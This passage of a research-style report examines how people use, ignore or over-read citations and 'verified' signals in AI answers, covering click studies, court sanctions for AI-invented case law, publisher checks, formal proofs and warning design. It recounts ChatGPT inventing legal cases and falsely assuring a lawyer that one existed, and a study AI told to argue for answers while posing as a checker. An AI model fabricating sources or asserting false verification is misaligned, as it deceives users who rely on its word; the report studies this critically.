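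Most people never clicked on a source in any layout. The average was lowest, at 0.32 clicks per person, when hovering over a citation opened a preview with the page's title, site and a snippet of text. It was highest, at 0.85, when the details were in a collapsed list. Some people may have learned all they wanted from the preview, so counting only clicks would miss their use of the source. Counting hovers would overstate use, since some are accidental.

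Even citing a source doesn't show that someone has read it. In a second experiment in *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026), people had to cite at least four sources in their essays, but they could drag in a citation from the chatbot's answer without opening the page.

The task seems to matter at least as much as the layout:

| Who was reading | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia readers, 2019 | Page views with a click on a reference | 0.29% |
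| Google users, March 2025 | Visits to a page with an AI summary that led to a cited source | 1% |
| Asta users, 2025 | Reports with a click through to a paper | 3.8% (low quality) to 5.5% (high quality) |
| Kim's participants, answering factual questions | Answers with sources where they opened at least one | about 25% |

These groups used different systems, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Much of the difference probably comes from what people were trying to do, since Kim's participants are unlikely to have understood citations 25 times better than Google's users.

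### What users say to the chatbot next

People can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message, taken from two collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 368,644 of these pairs, the reply contained a checkable claim and the user responded to it. A language model sorted those responses into accepting (carrying on without visible doubt), checking (such as asking for the source) and challenging (disputing or correcting the answer).

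Chatbots used the language of evidence, such as "research suggests", in 31.9% of these replies, but only 1.46% contained a link or another source that a user could inspect. A person reviewed about 20 of the replies flagged for such language and found that only two-thirds had been flagged correctly. Correcting for that lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, still about 15 times the share of replies with a source.

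The gap is partly due to what the collections preserved. Perplexity shows references with its answers, but only 0.5% of its replies in the data contained a written-out web address. The ChatGPT and Gemini exports had no comparable field for sources shown outside the text, so the figures don't measure how often users had no source to open.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the replies. They questioned replies with links more often than those without, the opposite of what we would expect if links made people less watchful. After adjustment for topic, length and platform, replies with a web address had 73% higher odds of being checked rather than accepted, and 86% higher odds of being challenged rather than accepted. For replies that used the language of evidence, the odds were only 18% and 7% higher.

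This doesn't show that links make people more critical. Chatbots often give links because a user asked for sources, and that user may already be sceptical. Other users may have opened the link, found that it didn't support the answer and said so, which would count as a challenge.

"Accepting" is just as ambiguous. It would include both users who opened every source, found that they all supported the answer and moved on to the next question, and users who opened nothing. It was also the least reliable label, since a human reviewer agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels in a sample, compared with 89% for checking and 92% for challenging.

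How often users questioned replies also varied with the subject. Biswas and Lin identified the 10% of longer conversations in which users questioned the most replies. These made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. Someone who tries a suggested computer fix soon learns whether it works, without opening a source.

### Votes for answers with more citations

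On *Search Arena*, people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the one they prefer. Across more than 12,000 votes, people tended to prefer answers with more citations.

Some of this may be due to length, since longer answers also tended to win and have more room for citations. Systems that retrieved more web pages cited more of them, and at least one did better as a result. Perplexity's sonar-pro model won 63.9% of its comparisons on a high retrieval setting and 57.6% on a medium one.

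Voters favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, but this finding comes from only about 800 conversations, in which a language model judged whether each page supported the claim. In some cases, the page it called irrelevant covered a related subject, or the claim went slightly beyond the page's content. A voter could open such a page and still miss the problem, so the votes don't show that people left the sources unopened.

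Voters did, however, tend to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. They could see which site an answer cited without opening the page, but they had to open it to check whether it supported the claim.

### What not clicking shows

Over-reading a citation can lead people to leave the source unopened, but most other reasons for not opening it involve no mistake about the citation. The table lists the main possible reasons and the evidence that would point to each.

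| Reason for not opening the source | What researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The reader thinks the citation proves the answer | More checking once the reader learns that nobody compared the source with the answer |
| The reader doesn't care whether the answer is right | Little checking of any kind, even when a mistake would be costly |
| The stakes are low | Little checking of trivial answers but much more of important ones |
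| The reader already knows the answer | Little checking by people who could answer correctly beforehand |
| The reader checks in another way | Few clicks, but further searches, visits to other sites or attempts to try out the advice |

In Pew's study, 65% of visits to pages with an AI summary ended in another Google search or a visit to a site not listed on the page. Some of these searches and visits may have been attempts to check the summary, since respondents to the survey by Warren and colleagues named searching online as one of their most common ways to check an AI's answer. Pew has the search terms and web addresses, so researchers could count how often the next search or site concerned the same subject.

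Researchers could also compare click rates for different kinds of questions. In the audit of Google's health answers, no cited page supported about 43% of the statements that had citations. Suppose the rate is the same for other subjects, and that opening a page and finding the passage takes one minute. By Herley's rule, checking is worthwhile only if relying on an unsupported statement would be worse for the reader than losing about 2.3 minutes. A 1% click rate would therefore be much more worrying for medical searches than for trivia, but Pew's average combines the two.

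It would take an experiment on everyday use to separate trust in the citation from the other reasons people leave sources unopened. An AI company could add a "verified" tick to the citations for a random half of its users and record how often each group opened the sources. The two groups would have the same stakes and knowledge on average, and the tick wouldn't make a source easier to open. If users with the tick opened fewer sources and didn't check more in other ways, they must have thought the tick had done some of the checking for them.

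They might be right, because a reader who only wanted to know whether a paper existed has no reason to open it once a program has found it. The researchers would therefore also need to ask some readers who didn't click whether they thought anyone had compared the source with the answer. Piccardi and colleagues mention earlier research that combined surveys with logs in this way to find out why people read Wikipedia.

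## Court cases, regulators' decisions and publishers' rules

Court cases give unusually detailed accounts of how people came to rely on citations that nobody had checked, because a judge can ask someone under oath why they didn't open a source, which click logs can't show. The cases are a poor guide to how often this happens.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's database gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel described the result in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

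Schwartz asked ChatGPT for case law, then for specific holdings, and then typed "show me more cases". ChatGPT made up cases and gave him excerpts from them, but never a full opinion. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing on 1 March 2023 after reading it for style, without looking up any of the cases.

At some point Schwartz searched for one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before 25 April, when the lawyers sent the court copies of the supposed decisions. By then Avianca's lawyers had said they couldn't find most of the cases.

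Schwartz's screenshots show that he also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find the cases on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Schwartz gave two accounts of the chatbot's assurance, and it misled him only in the first. His first sworn statement, in May, strongly suggested that he had asked the chatbot before giving the cases to the court and had believed its answer. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel found that these "shifting and contradictory explanations" undermined Schwartz's credibility.

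ChatGPT had only produced the kind of sentence someone might write after checking. No check had passed, so the assurance was also not a partial verification signal.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

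The filing cited some real cases alongside the fake ones, but Castel found that only one of the real cases supported the point it was cited for, and another did so in part. Schwartz testified that he had managed to "authenticate" two of ChatGPT's cases on his firm's database. Finding them there could show that they existed, but not that they helped his client.

The fake *Varghese* opinion cited several real cases that had nothing to do with its argument, including one about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. The volume and page number given for *Varghese* belonged to a real case, *J.D. v. Azar*, so an existence check that looked up the number without comparing the names would have passed the citation.

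Castel attached the fake opinion to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis at first imported the fake opinion's text and added links to the citations inside it, then replaced the text with an image within days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real one that shares its number.

### Real cases that don't say what was claimed

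Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. According to Hicks, it had passed 2,000 decisions by November 2026, and more than 800 of them involved licensed lawyers. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin separates invented cases from false quotations and misrepresented sources. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford says he also records the use of overturned cases.

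These entries show what people did with sources that existed:

| Decision | What the filing got wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, Israel, May 2025 | Quoted words that did not appear in a real judgment, which was about a different question | Motion denied |
| *USA v. Burke*, Florida, May 2025 | 13 false quotations from cases and four misrepresented cases | Motion dismissed, with an order to refile a corrected version |
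| *Concord v. Anthropic*, California, May 2025 | An expert gave a real article the wrong title and authors | Part of the brief struck out |
| *Andrade v. Tribunal Superior do Trabalho*, Brazil, May 2025 | Misstated a binding rule that is actually about military pay, and cited three invented cases | Case dismissed, double costs, lawyer referred to the bar |

In *Vechtel*, the judge was well placed to catch the error because the filing attributed the quotation to one of her own judgments. The lawyer in *Burke* had used Westlaw's AI tools as well as an OpenAI model. Charlotin's entry for that case lists no invented cases, so a check that the cited cases exist would probably have passed every case in the motion. In *Munir*, a UK tribunal decision from November 2025, Charlotin counts one invented case and four misrepresented ones, so the same check would have caught one of the five problems.

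False quotations are easier to catch than other misuses of a real case, because a program can search the opinion for the quoted words and nobody has to judge what the case means. But a genuine quotation can still mislead, for example if the sentence before it reverses its meaning.

Courts also find it easier to punish an invented case than a misread one. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer certifies that the legal arguments in a filing rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not "existing law", so citing one can't meet that standard. He also quoted an earlier ruling that "merely incorrect legal statements" do not justify sanctions under the rule. A lawyer accused of misreading a real case can defend her reading, which will sometimes be right.

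Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must verify that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". It isn't clear whether "accurately cited" covers a case whose name, number and date are correct but which doesn't support the argument.

Lawyers distorted real cases long before AI. Castel mentions a lawyer who changed what a court had held by cutting words out of a quotation. The appeal judges admonished the lawyer but imposed no sanction. AI may add to the problem when lawyers replace fake cases in a hurry. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal, *LeTennier*, in which the opening brief cited six cases that didn't exist. After the other side noticed, the borrower's side responded with more fake cases and with irrelevant real ones.

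### Why the decisions can't give a rate

A false citation has to pass through several filters before it reaches Charlotin's list:

1. An opposing lawyer, a judge or a clerk must notice it.
2. The judge must discuss it in a written decision, in more than a passing reference.
3. The judge must find, or at least imply, that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods. (Charlotin makes a few exceptions where nobody confirmed that the party had used AI.)
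4. Charlotin, or somebody who writes to him, must come across the decision.

Nobody knows how many false citations are stopped. Nobody counts the filings that people write with AI, so it is impossible to calculate what share contain false citations. Even if the list were complete, 2,000 decisions could come from carelessness by a tiny share of filers or a large one.

The filters also favour invented cases, because a clerk can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to find out that a lawyer misdescribed it. Misrepresented cases therefore probably make up a much smaller share of the list than of actual filings. A Canadian count, Zheng (2026), found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, but it excludes misrepresented cases because it looked only for decisions that flagged fictitious citations.

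Even the counts of cases that courts caught differ. According to UNC Law Library, in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 US decisions, while Lexis had put a warning about suspected AI citations on 889 and Westlaw on 797. The gap was widest for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 decisions, Lexis 216 and Westlaw 152.

The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% written that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, reported a total of 2,184 by 12 October 2026. People are probably filing more AI-written documents, but the list would also grow if judges had learned what to look for, opponents had started running free citation checkers, or more people were sending Charlotin cases.

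### What publishers now check

Academic publishers found invented references in papers that reviewers had already approved. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, announced in December 2025 that it had found more than 50 in papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR. A month later it announced 100 in papers that NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, had accepted. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, checked the final versions of its 2026 papers and found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 of them. ACL's organisers issued a statement on "desk rejecting" such papers, or turning them down without relying on reviewers. Nature reported that researchers who use hallucinated references would face a ban from the preprint site arXiv.

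These measures all target works that don't exist. Authors and reviewers are still responsible for checking that a real work supports the sentence that cites it. The ACL result suggests that reviewers rarely check, since a reviewer who tried to compare an invented paper with the claim would have discovered that the paper didn't exist.

It still makes sense to punish invented references, because nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. The author either copied the reference unchecked or made it up, and editors don't need to know which. Topaz and colleagues could not tell whether each fabricated reference in their audit came from AI, deliberate manipulation or a paper mill (a business that sells fake research papers).

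An editor can learn much less from a clean reference list. Careless authors can now run a free checker before they submit and delete whatever it flags, and the remaining references may still not support the text. If every author does this, nearly every paper will pass, and passing will no longer help editors tell careful authors from careless ones, much as the padlock no longer helps users tell honest sites from phishing sites.

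Penalties also make false alarms more harmful. David Jurgens, a signatory of ACL's statement, also wrote HalRef, the checker that flagged most of the sound references in a small test by Badalova and Mayr. Badalova and Mayr advise people to check every flag by hand. An organiser who rejected papers because of such flags alone would lose a lot of honest work.

### Regulators and signs that promise too much

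Courts and publishers mostly deal with people who relied on a bad citation, while consumer regulators deal with whoever displays a misleading sign and ask what an ordinary person would take it to mean.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against TRUSTe, the company whose privacy seal Edelman had found more often on untrustworthy sites than on trustworthy ones. TRUSTe had said that it rechecked certified companies every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit in 2008. It settled and agreed to pay $200,000.

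The FTC accused TRUSTe of failing to do the checking it advertised, not of setting too narrow a test. Its case didn't depend on whether the certified sites treated people badly. If TRUSTe had rechecked every site on time, this charge would have failed, even though people could have over-read the seal just as much.

The FTC's Green Guides, which advise companies on environmental advertising, address over-reading much more directly. The 2012 edition warns that a seal that doesn't convey its basis is likely to suggest that the product is good for the environment in general. Companies can hardly ever prove such a broad claim, so the guides tell them not to use these seals without clear and prominent wording that limits the claim to specific benefits. A seal can therefore be deceptive even if the certifier did every test properly. The guides aren't binding, so the FTC would still have to show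 that a particular seal was deceptive. They cover only environmental claims, but the same reasoning would apply to a tick that reads "verified" without naming the check.

Twitter used to give a blue tick to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. After Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, it began selling the tick to subscribers. In December 2025 the European Commission decided that this was deceptive, because anyone could pay to be "verified" without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, which left users more exposed to impersonation scams. EU law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them from falsely claiming to have done so.

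The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaching rules on advertising records and researchers' access to data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in early 2026.

Users who trusted the blue tick may have read it correctly when they first learned what it meant. Their reading became wrong when the company changed the check but kept the icon. The same could happen to an AI citation tick if a company stopped checking that the source supports the claim, checked only that the source exists, and kept the same design.

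### Proofs "checked in Lean"

Mathematics has a much stronger check, but people can over-read that too. In Lean, a proof assistant, mathematicians write a statement and its proof as code. A small core program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the ones before. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, barring a bug in Lean. But most people read the theorem in ordinary prose, and the kernel doesn't check that the prose matches the code.

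Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a statement in Lean can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. An obvious way to write it in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The code compiles, but the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

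A mistake like that one gets noticed, since nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found one in a set of problems used to test AI systems. The code assumed that no number below N was a period of a certain pattern, but in Lean zero always counts as a period, so the assumption could never hold and a proof of any conclusion would have passed. Their automated search of about 10,000 problem statements found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, including false statements and others that were true only because their assumptions were impossible. Many of the problems were copies or revised versions of each other, so the figure isn't an error rate.

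The code may also state less than the article does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Unlike the court cases, these come from a known total. The headline result of one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the headline result, but a reader who saw the paper and code together could easily assume it did.

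Sometimes the code correctly states a question other than the intended one. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a statement of Problem 124 from the list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean accepted the proof. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, explained that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to address the harder one in the original paper. Bloom still called it a correct proof of a question that Erdős had asked in at least one place. Whether "AI solves Erdős problem 124" was an over-reading therefore depended on which version the reader had in mind.

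An expert can usually compare the code with the prose quickly, but not always. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had managed to prove it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

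Readers may be unable to repeat even the part that Lean does check. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for the work until he had seen the code compile, which he managed on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

One way to narrow the gap is to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements reviewed by experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors have fixed 291 that did not match the intended mathematics, and they often find such errors when an AI system proves something suspiciously easily. In one case, repeated attempts to write an Erdős problem in Lean showed that the original prose was missing conditions. The collection already contained the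 Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, when a counterexample appeared in 2026, so mathematicians could check the counterexample against a statement that nobody had written to fit it.

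## Tests of ways to present a check

Most AI search engines put a number or label after a sentence, and clicking it opens the source. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, call this the standard design and give Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and You.com as examples. The number or label shows that the system attached a source to the sentence, but to find out why, a reader has to open the page and search it.

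Elicit, a tool for researchers, displays passages that closely match its answer, according to Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026). Scite, a scholarly search tool, sorts citations into supporting and contrasting ones. Users of Google's Gemini can press "Double-check response" under some answers. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* that this feature highlights accurate claims in green and dubious ones in red, and that clicking on a claim shows the sources.

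That description of the green may itself be an over-reading. In Li and Aral's experiment with a similar display, green meant only that Google had found similar content, which can contain the same mistake.

Researchers have mostly tested prototypes that resemble these products, not the products themselves.

### Warning people when a check fails

An AI company could show nothing when a citation passes and a warning when it fails, as Chrome now does with secure and insecure connections. Early research on browsers suggested this would not work. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people who were looking up information online (*Crying Wolf*, 2009). Between 55% and 100% ignored the warnings, depending on the warning and the website. Fewer than half of the people they surveyed could explain such a warning accurately. One said, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen",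 apparently mistaking it for a virus warning.

People heeded browser warnings more often in everyday use than in laboratory studies. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million warnings. Firefox users continued past only a tenth of malware and phishing warnings and a third of certificate warnings, but Chrome users continued past about 70% of certificate warnings.

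*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. (SSL is the older name for TLS.) The redesign replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

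For a month in 2014, Felt and colleagues tested the wording and the layout separately by showing users of pre-release Chrome one of four warnings at random.

| Warning | Share of warnings that users obeyed |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised the share of warnings that users obeyed by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Adding the new layout with a grey background raised it by another 26 points. When Google released that version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

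This happened even though people did not understand the warning much better. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on their computer or have their email read by a hacker. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, compared with 38% for the old Chrome text, but guessing would produce about 50%. Asked what a hacker might see after someone ignored the warning on a bank's website, 65% chose "All of the above", which included documents on the person's own computer.

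Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the warning, but settled for getting them to turn back. That compromise is reasonable when turning back is nearly always safe, but it is harder to apply to citations, because someone who learns that a source doesn't support a sentence can ignore the sentence, read the source or look elsewhere. A designer could hide the unsupported sentence until the reader asks for it and put a large "Read the source" button in its place. None of the experiments with AI users tested this design.

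Warnings also lose their effect if most of them are false. Felt's slides, also titled *Improving SSL warnings*, list causes of certificate errors that involve no attack, such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. False alarms of one kind can weaken warnings of another. People confuse certificate warnings with the more accurate ones about malware and phishing, so Google reserved the red background for those two.

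The new certificate warning showed no sign of losing its effect, but most Chrome users saw at most one a month. AI users could see citation warnings several times a day. Even Tong and colleagues' checker, which wrongly flagged only about 2% of good references, would raise a false alarm in about one in six answers with ten good references, and other checkers would do so in nearly every answer.

A different problem with support checks is that real failures are common. If 43% of the cited statements in Google's health answers lack support, even a perfect checker would have to put at least one warning on most answers. Readers would soon have to either ignore the warnings or stop using the answers. Warnings work best for rare failures, and in search engines' answers, invented references are currently much rarer than unsupported claims.

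### Passages and explanations

A system can show the relevant part of a source and let the reader judge whether it supports an answer, instead of reporting that it does. Irons and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. They used answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the answers plausible but wrong, and asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each.

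One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
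| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Irons and colleagues don't give the last two rows, which follow from the acceptance and accuracy rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People with an AI explanation accepted about three in five of the wrong answers, more than twice as many as people with the article. Those with passages caught at least as many mistakes as those with the article, and were faster, but they also rejected more of the right answers.

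The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, because accepting nearly everything works fairly well when 70% of the answers are right. If people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the study, the explanation group would make more correct judgments than the other two with an AI system that was wrong less than about 18% of the time. This calculation treats accepting a wrong answer as no worse than rejecting a right one, though lawyers and doctors would usually consider it worse.

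The explanations may also have been unusually misleading. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. But they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected. So participants thought they were reading the result of a check when they were mostly reading arguments for the answer. They rated the explanations as trustworthy as the articles, at 5.7 out of 7 for both. An AI that looked for mistakes might have helped them more.

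Passages can leave out something important. When an answer summarised several points, people seemed to do better with the whole article than with passages, though the difference was not quite significant (p=0.08). The experiment also can't show how many people would choose to look at a passage, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the material.

### How often people open evidence on the same page

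In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied whether people look at the evidence behind an AI system's verdicts. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with the system's verdict and its percentage of certainty. Participants could click to open two documents the system had used, which appeared on the same page. They had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research, and half of the verdicts were wrong.

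Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither. Kim's participants, whose sources were on other websites, opened far fewer. Part of the difference is probably that the new study's documents were easier to reach. But its participants were also there to judge the AI system, had up to five minutes per claim, and had read that the evidence was reasonably reliable. The 64% is better evidence of what people do when reading sources is their task than of what they would do at home.

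Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Since everyone could open the documents, the study can't show how much the evidence helped.

In the groups that also saw the AI system's reasons for its verdict or for being uncertain, 55–57% of people opened everything, compared with 83% of the group that saw only the verdict and the percentage. But the people who saw explanations didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

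This seems to contradict Irons and colleagues, whose explanations led people to accept many more wrong answers. The most likely reason is that their participants saw the explanation in place of the article, while people in the fact-checking study saw it beside documents that nearly everyone opened. That difference would also account for why explanations misled Kim's participants, who did not open most of their sources.

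Warren, Shklovski and colleagues left out the names of the sources so that opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. Many participants complained, and some tried to guess where a document came from. A few treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although anyone can put a number in a document. So readers can also over-read a passage shown without its source.

### Splitting an answer into claims

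One sentence in an AI answer can contain several claims, and a source may support only some of them. The prototype in *Attribution Gradients* lets a reader click a sentence to see its claims separately. For each claim, coloured bars count the excerpts that support or contradict it, and distinguish papers that report their own evidence from papers that cite someone else's. The reader can open an excerpt where it appears in the paper, or follow a second-hand claim to the study cited for it.

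Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the prototype on 15 students, nearly all of them studying for doctorates or medical degrees. Each student spent ten minutes examining one claim with the prototype and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that had the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 after the prototype and 2.87 after the chatbot.

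In a memory test, participants correctly identified 51% of the evidence after using the prototype and 17% after using the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because they chose the test items from evidence that their prototype displayed.

The study tested all the features together, so it can't show which of them helped. The software was too slow for a real search engine, and the researchers found some of the second-hand sources manually. They see the result as closer to an upper limit for such a design. They didn't test whether people would notice an unsupported claim.

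The coloured bars could mislead readers in a new way, because they count evidence only from the papers the answer cited. Six excerpts for a claim and one against it may therefore reflect which papers the AI system picked, but a reader could easily take the bars as a summary of the whole field.

*PaperTrail* splits both the answer and the source papers into claims. It marks claims in the answer that no paper supports and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. Existence and support checks can't find these omissions.

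Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each used *PaperTrail* for one task and ordinary source links for another. In both tasks they edited an AI-written text of about 300 words, using four papers on missions to Mars. Their average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with *PaperTrail* and 4.22 with the links, but they kept about the same amount of the AI's text. The edited versions scored 0.75 with *PaperTrail* and 0.73 with the links, where 1 means no changes. Participants found *PaperTrail* harder to use (4.48 against 5.05).

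The researchers suggest that learning a crowded new interface in about 20 minutes left people little energy for editing. The measure is also a poor guide to whether people relied on mistakes. Someone who checked every sentence, found no errors and changed nothing would count as relying completely on the AI. Changing "increases" to "decreases" could correct a serious error and hardly affect the score. A better test would put known errors in the text and count how many of them people corrected.

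The language model may not have deserved the lower trust either. In tests, the software that extracts claims found 88% of the claims that people had marked in one collection, but only 62% of those that another language model had marked in a second. If the software misses the claim in a paper that supports a sentence, the interface will presumably mark that sentence as unsupported.

### Showing the steps behind a number

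When an AI system analyses a spreadsheet, its claims come from calculations, which people can't check by opening a web page. Chatbots such as Gemini offer the code, but many users can't read it. Law and colleagues built a chatbot that shows the steps in words and charts when the user points at a number.

In one of their examples, a chatbot analyses visits to an online shop by mobile users in South Africa. It reports that the main loss of customers comes between adding an item to the cart and checking out, where 31.3% of users leave. The steps show that the chatbot got this figure by subtracting the 36% of these visitors who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who added something to their cart. So 31.3% is a share of all these visitors. Of those who had added something to their cart, 47% left. The chatbot's sentence could refer to either group, and a tick beside it would not show which one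 is meant.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people who worked with data. In the first, all ten statements were correct. People rated them much more accurate when they saw either the steps or the code than when they saw neither, and the steps had no significant advantage over the code. In the second, four of the ten statements were wrong. One gave a figure of "over 2,000 times" when the data showed 1,844. The ratings below run from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

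| | No explanation | Code | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People rated the wrong statements higher than the correct ones when they saw no explanation, but told them apart almost perfectly when they saw the steps. However, the steps came with red highlighting on every mistake, in both the sentence and the calculation, and never on a correct statement. People who saw the code got no highlighting. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people believe an error detector that is never wrong. The researchers would need a group that saw the steps without highlighting to learn what the steps add, and a group whose highlighting was sometimes wrong to learn how people cope with a real detector.

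People reading the code gave wrong statements an average rating close to zero, so many must have missed the problem. One wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs". In two of the four wrong statements, they did match. The chatbot's figure was meant to cover visitors aged 45 to 70, but the code omitted the age filter and calculated it for everyone. Someone who checks only whether the numbers agree will miss this error, much as checking that a cited paper exists won't reveal that it is about something else.

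Participants saw the steps already open beside each statement and rated accuracy without making any decision based on it. Law and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognises a wrong claim may still not know how to correct it.

### Choosing an icon and a word

In their 2016 paper on browser icons, Felt and colleagues describe the constraints on designers. An icon must be legible on a small screen. Its shape must make sense without colour, since about 8% of men are colour-blind. Where there is room, it should come with words, because millions of people who first went online by phone never learned the usual icons.

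Many browsers broke these rules. Chrome used a green lock for a secure connection and a red crossed-out lock for a seriously faulty one. At small sizes, the two look much alike to a colour-blind person. One phone browser showed a green shield on every site, whether or not the connection was secure. Green and red highlighting in an AI answer is also hard for a colour-blind reader to tell apart unless something besides colour distinguishes the two.

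Felt and colleagues also describe a conflict between two accurate signs. Someone could click past a warning about a malicious site and then see a neutral or positive icon in the address bar, because the connection was fine. Microsoft's Edge avoided this by changing the icon to match the warning. An AI product that checks both whether a reference exists and whether it supports the claim will face the same choice when a reference passes the first check and fails the second, since leaving the tick in place would be accurate but confusing.

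In one survey, 1,329 people who had installed a Chrome extension said what they thought an icon meant just after visiting a page that displayed it. Most had at least a basic understanding of the HTTPS icon, but many were unfamiliar with the one for ordinary HTTP. The respondents were unpaid volunteers, mostly young men interested in technology, so the general public probably understood less.

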